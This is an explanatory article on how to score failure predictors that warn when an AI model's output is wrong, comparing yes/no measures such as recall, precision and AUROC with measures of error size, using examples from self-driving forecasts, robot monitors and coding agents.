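# How to score failure predictors: yes/no accuracy and measures of error size

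## What failure predictors do and what is being scored

A failure predictor is a system that runs alongside another AI model, called the *base model*, and estimates whether that model's output is wrong, or how wrong it is, before the correct answer is known. Engineers add failure predictors where a mistake would be worse than a second try, such as in networks that read medical scans, robots that work near people, and software that drives cars. The predictor only outputs a warning or a number, and a doctor, a brake or a backup program must respond to it.

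In 1957, Chow studied models with a "reject option", which lets a model decline cases it would probably get wrong (recounted in *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019). Failure predictors today have the same aim, but there is still no settled way to tell a good one from a poor one. An evaluator can count how often a predictor's warnings are right or measure how much error it fails to flag, and the predictor that scores best on one measure may not score best on the other.

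### A forecast, an error and a warning

A self-driving car has to plan around where other cars will be in a few seconds, and a base model forecasts those positions. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) provides 250,000 recorded street scenes for building and testing such models. In each scene, the model receives five seconds of motion and must forecast the next six. Suppose the model forecasts that a car in the next lane will drive straight on, and six seconds later that car is 3 metres from the predicted point. The *error size* is then 3 metres. Nobody can measure this error until the six seconds are over, and by then the vehicle has already acted on the forecast, so a useful warning has to come earlier.

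Some failure predictors, called *error predictors*, estimate the size of the error directly in metres. Shao, Li and Wang (2023) built one in *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*. They trained a forecaster, froze it, and then trained a second network to estimate the distance between the predicted and true positions at each moment, using the forecaster's internal features and predicted path as inputs. The forecaster predicts positions up to three seconds ahead in half-second steps, so the second network outputs six distances for every road user.

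A *failure detector* outputs either a yes or no, or a score that an operator turns into a yes or no by choosing an alarm level. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) drew many possible futures from a forecaster and computed how bad each would be for the vehicle's own plan, using quantities such as time to collision. Their detector compares what actually happens with those samples and raises an alarm when it ranks among the worst of them, so the alarm comes while the forecast is going wrong. Work on robots aims to warn earlier. The system in *ReAP* (2026) first learns to recognise failure from camera images, then predicts the consequences of an action the robot has not yet taken and runs the same detector on the prediction.

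An error predictor becomes a failure detector once someone picks a cut-off in metres, but a failure detector can't be turned back into an error predictor. Suppose one forecast has a 90% chance of being 2.1 metres off and another has a 50% chance of being 15 metres off. If both errors exceed the cut-off, a detector that scores the probability of failure will rank the first forecast as more urgent, which is correct if only the probability of failure matters.

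### Unfamiliar inputs and honest probabilities

People often use out-of-distribution detectors as if they were failure predictors. These detectors flag inputs that look unlike the training data, but the base model may handle such inputs perfectly well. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) criticize pure novelty detectors for robots because they trigger on any new situation. Their own system raises an alarm only when the observations stay unfamiliar over several steps and the robot's candidate actions also vary widely. A model can also fail on an entirely ordinary input, which an out-of-distribution detector would not flag.

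Calibration is the second tool. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 40% of the answers it gives with 40% confidence are correct. A calibrated model can still fail to flag its errors. For example, a classifier that is right on 80% of its images and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that real calibration methods often make confidence less useful for separating the two. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs. Without any calibration method, a randomly chosen wrong answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one in 90.8% of pairs (this share is the AUROC, which the next section covers). With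 label smoothing, a popular method that softens the training targets, the figure fell to 81.9%. Another method, focal loss, left it at 90.7%.

### From metres to a yes or no

An evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure before judging whether a warning was right. The *failure threshold* is the error size above which an output counts as a failure, and the *failure label* is the yes or no that results from comparing the error with that threshold. Wilson and colleagues set the threshold at 2.0 metres, measured at the end of the forecast. An error of 1.9 metres is therefore a success, while errors of 2.1 and 15 metres get the same failure label.

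The failure threshold is easy to confuse with the alarm level, which is the score at which the failure predictor raises an alarm, before the truth is available. The evaluator chooses the failure threshold and applies it to the error size once the truth is known.

Wilson and colleagues use "miss rate" to mean the share of test cases in which none of the base model's forecasts ended within 2.0 metres of the truth. This measures the base model's performance, not how often a failure predictor misses a failure. It also depends on how many forecasts the rules allow per case. One baseline model in their tests had a miss rate of 0.84 with a single forecast and 0.42 with the best of six.

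Two metres is a convention, and the rival benchmark from Waymo uses a different one. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues against using a single distance, because an error that is small for a fast car far in the future is large for a slow one a second from now, and drifting into the wrong lane differs from arriving a little late. The benchmark therefore sets separate limits for sideways and lengthwise error. According to *ModeSeq* (2024), the lengthwise limit is always twice the sideways one, and both depend on speed. They are half their full size below 1.4 metres per second and grow in proportion up to 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h), so the same error in metres can count as a failure for a pedestrian but not for a car.

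The choice of threshold also changes how good a failure predictor looks. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, 2018) trained a model to steer from video and labelled a scene "Hazardous" if, at any time in the next two seconds, the model's steering or speed differed too much from the human driver's. They tried three definitions of "too much" and trained a separate failure detector for each, using the same driving model throughout. They used each detector to decide when to hand over to a human, and compared it with a schedule that handed over at regular intervals for the same share of driving time.

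| Failure threshold (steering, speed) | Safety gain over the fixed schedule, with 25% manual driving |
|---|---|
| 5°, 2 km/h | 19.0% |
| 7°, 3 km/h | 64.7% |
| 10°, 5 km/h | 153.7% |

Hecker and colleagues suspect that under the strict definition, noise in the recordings of human driving outweighs the signal. That seems plausible, because a difference of two kilometres per hour between a person and a machine is often not a mistake. Either way, the headline number differed eightfold when the definition of failure changed, and a reader who sees only one row can't know that.

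### Hits, misses and what follows an alarm

With a failure label on one side and an alarm on the other, every output falls into one of four boxes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (error above the threshold) | hit | miss |
| No failure | false alarm | correct silence |

In the driving case with a 2-metre threshold, a failure predictor makes a miss if it stays silent on the forecast that was 3 metres off, and a false alarm if it flags a forecast that turns out 0.5 metres off. Farid and colleagues point out that a detector can trivially avoid all misses by triggering all the time. Constant alarms would also make the car useless. Every evaluation therefore has to weigh misses against false alarms, and the weights depend on what happens after the alarm.

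In a hospital, a flagged case may go to a human doctor, and a false alarm takes some minutes of the doctor's time. In the vehicle that Hecker and colleagues imagine, a person takes the wheel. A robot may stop, switch to a safe fallback or ask an expert to demonstrate the task. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) interrupts the manoeuvre and brakes or plans again. If no candidate path passes its safety check, it brakes conservatively, although this braking has not passed the check either. A false alarm here means hard-to-explain braking in traffic, which is itself somewhat dangerous.

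The system's response to a warning also limits how useful a correct warning is. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on a monitor that detects when a car can no longer complete its planned route. In all 30 unsuccessful test runs with randomised faults, the fallback activated but did not suffice, and 24 of those runs ended in a safety failure of the vehicle. A table of hits and misses would correctly credit the monitor with successes in those runs, but it would give a misleading picture of how the car performed.

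If we could put a number on how good or bad each outcome is, we could calculate which of two failure predictors is better. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) doubt that this is practical in many applications, and give the example of rating how bad it is for an autopilot to disengage. Römer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by limiting the rate of false alarms. They set their alarm levels from a small number of successful runs, because staging failures to collect data would endanger the robot. Under the usual assumption that future runs resemble the earlier ones, this puts an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, but not on the rate of misses.

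### Coverage, selective risk and generalised risk

The alternative to pricing is to track how much the system still does on its own and how much error remains in that part. An output is *accepted* if it goes into use without an alarm. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that the system accepts. *Selective risk* is the mean loss among the accepted outputs, and *generalised risk* is the total loss of the accepted outputs divided by the number of all outputs, including those that raised an alarm. For N outputs, let ℓᵢ be the loss of output i, and let aᵢ be 1 if the system accepts it and 0 if not. Then, with every sum running over all N outputs:

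coverage = Σ aᵢ / N

selective risk = Σ ℓᵢaᵢ / Σ aᵢ

generalised risk = Σ ℓᵢaᵢ / N

Generalised risk therefore equals coverage times selective risk. Most of the literature sets the loss to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, which makes selective risk the share of accepted outputs that are failures. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 experiments, a network misclassified about 6.5% of all CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 0.9% of those it kept after declining the 21% in which it had least confidence. The formulas also work with other losses, such as an error in metres. *SelectiveNet* defines coverage and selective risk for any loss, including squared error. A loss that grows with error size or harm is a *graded loss*.

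Suppose forecast A is off by 0.5 metres, B by 2.5 metres and C by 9 metres. With a 2-metre threshold, B and C are failures. The table shows what remains with no alarm, and then with a single alarm on each forecast in turn.

| Alarm on | Coverage | Selective risk, 0/1 loss | Generalised risk, 0/1 loss | Selective risk, metres | Generalised risk, metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
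| A | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 5.75 | 3.83 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 4.75 | 3.17 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

An alarm on A is a false alarm. With error measured in metres, it raises selective risk, because the accepted forecasts are now worse on average, and slightly lowers generalised risk, because A's half metre of error no longer counts. Selective risk is useful to someone who has an accepted output and wants to know how far to trust it. Generalised risk measures the damage from accepted errors across the whole stream of outputs. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced it for that purpose in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, arguing that selective risk ignores the rejected cases. A false alarm never raises generalised risk, and a system that rejects everything has a generalised risk of zero, so the figure means little without coverage.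 Selective risk needs coverage too, because a system can keep it very low by accepting only a few easy cases.

The rows for B and C matter most for safety. Each alarm is a hit and leaves one miss, and the two rows are identical in every column with 0/1 loss. But the alarm on C leaves less than a third as much error in metres as the alarm on B.

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, used AUROC to evaluate warnings about a wrongly classified manoeuvre, such as a left turn mistaken for a right one. For errors in the predicted path, they judged AUROC unsuitable and instead measured the mean error of the forecasts that remained after they removed the most uncertain ones. Even the choice between summaries of risk and coverage can change the results. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets and found that replacing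 a summary of selective risk with one of generalised risk substantially changed the rankings of those scores on five of the six.

A carmaker with two failure predictors for the same base model may find that one gives more correct warnings and the other lets through less error, measured in metres. It can install only one, so someone has to decide which score to base the choice on when missed errors can injure people.

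## Yes/no labels and the measures built on them

The carmaker's simplest option is to count how often each predictor's warnings are right. Let H, M, F and S be the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. The common measures are then:

accuracy = (H + S) / (H + M + F + S)

recall = H / (H + M)

false-alarm rate = F / (F + S)

precision = H / (H + F)

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

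Recall is the share of failures that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real failures. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of successes. It is easy to confuse with one minus precision, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of all alarms. The two can differ greatly when failures are rare.

### Rare failures

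Suppose a base model fails on 100 of 10,000 outputs. One detector never raises an alarm. Another catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises false alarms on 495 (5%) of the 9,900 successes.

| | Silent detector | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 5% |
| Precision | undefined | 15.4% |

Plain accuracy ranks the silent detector above the working one because successes make up 99% of the cases. Balanced accuracy gives failures as a group the same weight as successes, so the silent detector scores 50%, the same as a coin flip. But the working detector's balanced accuracy of 92.5% doesn't show that more than five in six of its alarms are false.

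Precision depends on how often the base model fails. If p is the share of outputs that are failures, Bayes' rule gives:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to tell operators what an alarm means. The paper presents a monitor for vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one setting, the alarm levels guarantee, with 90% confidence, a recall of at least 35% and a false-alarm rate of at most 20%. Because about 58% of the episodes in the simulated benchmark were failures, these guarantees imply a precision of at least 70.7%. If the robot failed once in 100 episodes, the same guarantees would imply a precision of at least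 1.7%.

### Measures that need no alarm level

All five formulas require a fixed alarm level, but an evaluator may want to judge a detector's scores before anyone has chosen one. AUROC compares every failure with every success:

AUROC = (pairs in which the failure has the higher score + half of the tied pairs) / (number of failures × number of successes)

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. Suppose three failures have alarm scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and four successes have scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Matching each failure with each success gives twelve pairs. The failure at 0.9 outranks all four successes, the one at 0.7 outranks three and the one at 0.3 outranks two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

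AUROC averages over all alarm levels, including ones that nobody would use. The *false-alarm rate at 95% recall* uses only one level. The evaluator lowers the alarm level until at least 95% of the failures raise an alarm, then reports the share of successes that also raise one. In the example, this means catching all three failures, which requires an alarm level of 0.3. Two of the four successes also raise alarms at that level, so the rate is 50%.

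Neither measure depends on how rare failures are, so both can make a detector look better than it will be in use. *Beyond the Norms* (Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors for models that predict a number, and reported the false-alarm rate at 90% recall. On the "naval" data set, where 2.6% of the outputs were failures, one of the paper's detectors had an AUROC of 0.967 and a false-alarm rate of 11%. By the formula above, its precision at 90% recall would be about 18%.

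### The effect of the failure threshold

Hecker and colleagues trained a new detector for each definition of failure, so their eightfold range of results mixes the effects of definition and training. Altieri and colleagues make it possible to separate these effects.

They call the failure threshold a tolerance, ε. The best possible detector raises an alarm on input x whenever the probability that the error exceeds ε, given x, is above the alarm level. Nobody knows that probability, so their baseline detectors estimate it. Each fits a distribution of the true values that could go with each input, then computes how much of that distribution lies further than ε from the base model's prediction. One baseline fits the distribution by its quantiles, and another fits a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the input. The table shows their results on a data set called "energy", with error measured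 as a percentage of the prediction.

| Tolerance | Outputs that are failures | AUROC × 100, quantile baseline | AUROC × 100, bell-curve baseline | False-alarm rate at 90% recall, quantile | False-alarm rate at 90% recall, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46.8% | 71.1 | 74.9 | 76% | 62% |
| 3.5% | 21.0% | 80.5 | 78.3 | 64% | 53% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 91.3 | 81.9 | 35% | 40% |

The quantile baseline's AUROC rises by 20 points with no refitting. The baseline fits the distribution without using the tolerance, and uses it only in the second step, to recompute its score. The base model doesn't change either. By contrast, the new detectors that Altieri and colleagues propose learn from training examples already sorted into failures and successes, so each tolerance needs a newly trained detector.

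The choice of tolerance also affects which baseline looks better. The bell curve leads at 2% and the quantile baseline leads at 5%. At 3.5% the quantile baseline has the higher AUROC but also the higher false-alarm rate, so these two yes/no measures rank the detectors differently. These changes in ranking are only suggestive, because AUROC varied across ten repetitions at 5%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points for the quantile baseline and 12.1 for the bell curve.

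A looser tolerance can raise or lower the score. On a data set called "wine", the quantile baseline's AUROC fell from 91.9 to 71.3 as the tolerance rose from 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. So no simple correction makes results at different thresholds comparable. Altieri and colleagues regard each tolerance as a fundamentally different detection problem, and advise users to set it by the error they can accept. They also point out that if every input has the same chance of exceeding the tolerance, a detector has no differences to find. A low AUROC can therefore come from the threshold and the data as well as from a poor detector.

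### When the alarm comes

A robot's task has a single outcome, success or failure, but a detector can raise an alarm at any of hundreds of moments before the task ends. In *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020), Ablett, Marić and Kelly treated failure prediction for robots as ordinary yes/no classification. For one of the methods they compared, they counted an alarm at any point in a failed episode as a hit, so an alarm in the last tenth of a second scored the same as one at the start.

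Römer and colleagues proposed *timestep-wise accuracy* to reward early alarms. It is balanced accuracy, except that a correct alarm at time t scores 1 − t/T instead of 1, where T is the maximum length of an episode. A correct alarm after 30 of 100 steps scores 0.7. A detector that flags every episode at the first step scores 1 on failures and 0 on successes, for an overall score of 0.5. A detector that never raises an alarm also scores 0.5. A detector that makes no mistakes but raises every alarm at T/2 scores 0.75.

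Römer and colleagues tested their system, FIPER, on three simulated tasks and two with real robots. Averaged over the five, it had a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.65 and a balanced accuracy of 0.78, and its correct alarms came 30% of the way through the task on average. The best earlier method reached 0.60 and 0.69, and its correct alarms came 35% of the way through. All these methods benefited from having their settings chosen for timestep-wise accuracy on the same tasks.

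The single-task results are more informative about the measure. ACE is the half of FIPER that measures only how widely the robot's candidate actions vary. STAC is an earlier method that checks whether successive plans agree.

| Task and detector | Balanced accuracy | Mean time of correct alarms (share of T) | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a rope, FIPER | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
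| Folding a rope, ACE | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, STAC | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, ACE | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

On the rope task, the ranking flips in favour of the faster detector, as intended. On the block task, STAC and ACE have the same balanced accuracy, but STAC has the higher timestep-wise accuracy even though ACE's alarms come much earlier. This happens because lateness lowers the score only for hits, while a correct silence always scores 1. The averages imply that STAC caught only about half of the failures and rarely raised a false alarm, while ACE caught nearly all of them and raised many false alarms. Ranking STAC higher is hard to accept for a robot near people, because it detects failures later and has about half the recall.

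The formula also measures time from the start of the episode, not from the harm. If a robot drops a cup at 10% of the episode, an alarm at 20% scores 0.8 even though it is too late. An alarm at 60% that comes before a drop at 70% scores 0.4. Podolinsky and colleagues avoid this by having a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, mark the moment in each video when the mistake becomes apparent. They count an alarm as a hit only if it comes no later than that moment. Results can then depend on the marking. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, their monitor was narrowly ahead of a rival, but it fell behind when they moved every marked failure one second later. In the larger simulated benchmark, the same shift did not change its rank.

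### What a pooled AUROC compares

AUROC has another weakness when an evaluator pools outputs from tasks of very different difficulty. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied this in coding agents, which are language models that fix reported software bugs by reading code, editing files and running tests. Runs are long and often fail, so developers want to know early whether to stop a run, restart it or hand the bug to another model.

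They used one run by each of seven models on each of the 500 bug reports, or issues, in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Their failure predictors used what the agent had written and done in its first 20 steps, but not the identity of the issue or model. For comparison, they scored each issue's difficulty as the share of 16 other models that failed on it. This score uses no information from the run itself.

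| Score | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, pairs from the same issue |
|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Which model was running | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| Predictor reading the last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 |
| Predictor reading all steps so far | 0.630 | 0.610 |

Of the 494,109 pairs of a failed and a successful run, 99.66% compared runs on different issues. A score can therefore rank almost all pairs well just by recognising hard issues. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with a toy case in which half of the issues are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Nothing else affects the outcome. In 81% of the pairs, the failure comes from a hard issue and the success from an easy one, so a difficulty score ranks them correctly. In the other 18% that count towards the score, both runs come from the same kind of issue and tie, and ties count as half, which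 adds 9 points. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the score contains no information about a run beyond the difficulty of its issue.

The within-issue check keeps only pairs in which both runs attempted the same issue. Both runs then have the same difficulty score, so every pair is a tie and that score's AUROC drops to 0.5. The predictors still reach about 0.6, but they can do this without knowledge of the particular run. Each model tried each issue only once, so the two runs in a pair always come from different models, and a predictor can do well by recognising the weaker model from its style of work. Shi and Assunção therefore split the pairs by which model had failed. The predictors ranked 68–69% of pairs correctly when the weaker model had failed and the stronger one had succeeded, but only about 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the reverse was true. Adding a predictor's score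 to issue difficulty and model identity changed the pooled AUROC by an amount statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 versions they tried.

These were fairly simple predictors tested on a single benchmark, and only about 1,700 pairs came from the same issue, so a better predictor may well find information in the run that helps predict the outcome. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older models, chance differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, which suggests that runs do contain such information.

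Whether the pooled figure misleads depends on how the alarm is used. Someone choosing which of 500 finished repairs to review gains a lot from knowing which issues are hard, so the pooled AUROC is a fair summary of how well the predictor helps with that job. But restarting a run only helps if that particular run went wrong, so the within-issue figure is the relevant one for that decision. The same distinction applies to any test that mixes easy and hard cases, such as empty motorways and crowded junctions.

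### Labels for the kind of failure

An evaluator can also replace the single label "failure" with several. Podolinsky and colleagues sorted failed robot episodes into ten classes, including grasping the wrong object, failing to grip the right one, knocking something over, putting an object in the wrong place and getting stuck. How common each class is depends heavily on the setting. In one simulated benchmark, acting on the wrong object made up 37.0% of the failures. On the real robot, 56.7% of the failures were failed grasps and only 1.2% involved the wrong object.

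Because the classes are so uneven, a monitor can again get high plain accuracy by always naming the most common one. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy. They merge the rarest classes, compute the share of each class's failures that the monitor names correctly, and average those shares. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the monitor's first guess at the time of its alarm scored 25.5%, compared with 14.3% for always naming the most common class. Its best three guesses included the right class 59.9% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42.9%. With the real robot on an unfamiliar task, the first guess scored only 21.7%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

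Even a modest guess could help an operator, who might stop the robot or call a person based on the riskiest of the three suggested classes. Someone could also compute recall separately for the classes that matter most. But a class is only a coarse guide to harm. The class for displaced objects covers anything the robot knocks over, pushes away or drops, so a cup nudged aside and a cup smashed on the floor get the same label.

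### Equal labels, equal weight

These measures use the size of an error only to decide whether it exceeds the failure threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 metres and two forecasts are 2.1 and 15 metres off. If predictor P raises an alarm only on the larger error and predictor Q only on the smaller, they have identical recall, precision and accuracy. Timestep-wise accuracy could separate them only if one alarm came earlier, and class labels only if the two failures were of different kinds. Similarly, a false alarm on a forecast 1.9 metres off counts the same as one on a forecast 10 centimetres off. With more outputs, one predictor can have higher accuracy than another while letting through more error, as a later example with ten outputs shows.

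Reporting results at several thresholds recovers some of the lost information. At 10 metres, only the larger error is a failure, so P has a recall of 1 and Q a recall of 0. If the alarms stay fixed, this idea can be taken all the way. Let M(τ) be the number of misses when the failure threshold is τ metres. An error of 15 metres that raises no alarm counts as a miss at every threshold below 15, so it contributes exactly 15 to the area under M(τ). Summed over all outputs:

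∫₀^∞ M(τ) dτ = total error, in metres, of the outputs that raised no alarm

This is 2.1 metres for P and 15 metres for Q. An evaluator who calculates this no longer needs a failure threshold and can use the errors directly.

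## Measures of how well error size is predicted

Because an error predictor estimates the size of the error itself, an evaluator can check how close each estimate came to the truth. Let eᵢ be the true error size of output i and êᵢ the predicted one. For N outputs:

mean absolute error = Σ |êᵢ − eᵢ| / N

mean squared error = Σ (êᵢ − eᵢ)² / N

These names usually refer to a base model's error, but here they refer to the error predictor's. If a forecast is off by 3 metres and the error predictor estimated 2 metres, the error predictor is off by 1 metre.

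### Good estimates and good rankings

Suppose a base model makes ten forecasts, of which nine are off by 1 metre and one is off by 50 metres. The table compares four error predictors. Its last column gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted errors are in the same order as the true ones.

| Predicted error, in metres | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
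| 1 for all ten | 4.9 | 240.1 | undefined |
| 5.9 for all ten | 8.8 | 216.1 | undefined |
| 7 for the nine, 50 for the last | 5.4 | 32.4 | 1 |
| 0.07 for the nine, 0.5 for the last | 5.8 | 245.8 | 1 |

The first predictor has the lowest mean absolute error but doesn't identify the dangerous forecast. Among constant predictions, the median error always gives the lowest mean absolute error, and the median doesn't depend on how large the worst error is. The mean error, here 5.9 metres, is the constant prediction with the lowest mean squared error. The third predictor has by far the lowest mean squared error overall because it predicts the largest error correctly. Squared error doesn't measure ranking either, since the fourth predictor has the highest mean squared error but still ranks the dangerous forecast highest.

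Whether a predictor is useful depends on the alarm rule. If the rule fixes the number of alarms, the predictor only has to rank the forecasts correctly. For example, a person who can check one forecast in ten would pick the right one using either the third or the fourth predictor. If the rule sets a limit in metres, the predicted sizes must be accurate. A car that brakes whenever the predicted error exceeds 2 metres would brake for all ten forecasts with the third predictor and for none with the fourth.

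Rabanser and Papernot make the same point about classifiers in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). Rescaling confidence scores without reordering them does not change which outputs are accepted at any coverage. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a common rescaling method improved calibration but barely brought the classifier's ordering closer to perfect. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the outputs, helped most.

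A mean absolute or squared error also needs a baseline. In the example, a constant prediction has an error of 4.9 metres. For base models that output a probability, *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter baseline, the model's own estimate of its loss. If the model gives an event probability p, its estimated average squared loss is p(1 − p), or 0.21 for a 30% forecast. A loss predictor's score is how much lower its mean squared error is than the self-estimate's. The paper proves that a loss predictor can do clearly better than the self-estimate only if the base model is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the loss predictor can identify. A hospital's loss predictor might do so by using patient histories that the base model never received.

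### What rank correlation counts

The usual measure of ranking for error predictors is Spearman's rank correlation. The evaluator ranks the outputs by predicted error and again by true error. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of output i and there are no ties, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

A Spearman correlation (ρ) of 1 means that the predictor's scores and the true errors put the outputs in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no tendency either way. When the true errors are only yes/no labels, ρ ranks predictors on a given test set in the same order as AUROC, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out. But the scales differ. In a large test set without tied scores, where a share p of the outputs fail, ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1). If 1% of the outputs fail, a perfect detector has a ρ of only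 0.17.

Because ρ uses only ranks, it can't show whether predictions are a hundred times too small. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), a study of models that simulate atoms, therefore also checks their scale. It sorts the outputs by predicted uncertainty into 15 groups of equal size and compares the average predicted squared error in each group with the average true squared error.

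The more serious problem for safety is that ρ gives every place in the ranking the same weight, however large the error. Suppose nine forecasts are off by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 metres, and a tenth is off by 50 metres. Predictor A puts the first nine in the right order but ranks the 50-metre error as the smallest. Predictor B correctly ranks the 50-metre error as the largest but puts the other nine in reverse order.

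| | Rank correlation | Error left after one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.45 | 86 m |
| Predictor B | −0.45 | 45 m |

Predictor A spends its alarm on the 9-metre error and lets the 50-metre one through. Anyone who chose by rank correlation would install it.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the measure. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, advise against it and recommend a summary of sparsification curves instead. These curves plot the error that remains as the most uncertain outputs are removed. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) argues the opposite, because a more accurate base model can improve the sparsification summary even when uncertainty estimates are no better.

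Part of the evidence against rank correlation looks unreliable. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues generated data with noise that varied from input to input, and reported a ρ of 0.03 between the true noise level and the size of the error. A direct calculation from their description gives about 0.5. Even then, a predictor that gave the exact noise level would score far below 1, because a noisy input often produces a small error by chance. A reported ρ is therefore hard to judge without knowing the highest value the data allow. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which predicts the errors of a model that ranks shares, reports a ρ of about 0.19, which could be poor or close to the highest achievable value.

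### Signed and unsigned errors

A *signed* error has a direction as well as a size. If a forecast places a car 10 metres too far ahead, the signed error is +10, and if 10 metres too far back, it is −10. The *unsigned* error is 10 in both cases. One argument for training an error predictor on signed errors is that they contain more information, and anyone can drop the sign afterwards.

Signed errors in opposite directions cancel when they are averaged. Suppose that on a certain kind of junction the base model's predictions are 10 metres too far ahead half the time and 10 metres too far back the other half. An error predictor that learns the average signed error will output 0 there, while one that learns the average unsigned error will output 10. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so dropping the sign after averaging can lower the estimate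 but never raise it.

In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) use "assessor" for an external system that predicts another model's loss on a new example from the example and a description of the model, without needing to see the model's output. They tested whether it is better to train an assessor on the loss its users care about, or to train it on a different loss and then convert its predictions.

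The main experiments used ten data sets in which the base models predict a number, such as a house price, a life expectancy or the severity of a patient's Parkinson's disease. The sets ranged from 145 software projects to 43,597 songs. Base models were trained on each set in 255 configurations, which all used decision trees but differed in algorithm and settings. Their errors were recorded on examples held back from training. Of these examples, 70% were used to train assessors and 30% to test them, and each example stayed in the same part for every base model. There were four kinds of assessor, including linear regression, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

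They compared three losses, each in a signed and an unsigned version. Simple error is the plain difference, and squared error multiplies the difference by its own size. Logistic loss rises quickly at first and then flattens out. For a base model with a mean absolute error of m and a signed error of e, the signed logistic loss is:

2 / (1 + exp(−Be)) − 1, where B = ln 3 / m

The constant B gives the loss a magnitude of 0.5 when the error equals m. The table shows how the three unsigned losses differ for a large error.

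| Error, as a multiple of m | Simple (in units of m) | Squared (in units of m²) | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 |

For each pair of losses, one assessor learned to predict the target loss directly. Another learned to predict a substitute loss, and its predictions were then converted to the target loss. The substitute gained a point for each data set on which its assessor's rank correlation was significantly higher than the direct assessor's, and lost a point for each on which it was significantly lower. With ten data sets, scores could range from −10 to 10.

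With XGBoost as the assessor, signed errors were poor substitutes for unsigned ones as training targets. Signed squared error scored −9 as a substitute for unsigned squared error, losing nine comparisons and tying one. It was the worst training target overall and did badly even as a substitute for other signed losses. Unsigned logistic loss was the best training target, scoring 3 as a substitute for unsigned simple error and 8 for unsigned squared error. The other kinds of assessor showed a similar pattern. These scores make the differences in rank correlation look larger than they were.

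Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that squared error penalises outliers twice. An error ten times as large becomes a target a hundred times as large, and if the assessor's training also minimises squared error, a few such targets can dominate what it learns. Many outliers are also noise that no assessor could predict. Logistic loss limits their influence. With a signed squared target, large values dominate and errors in opposite directions cancel.

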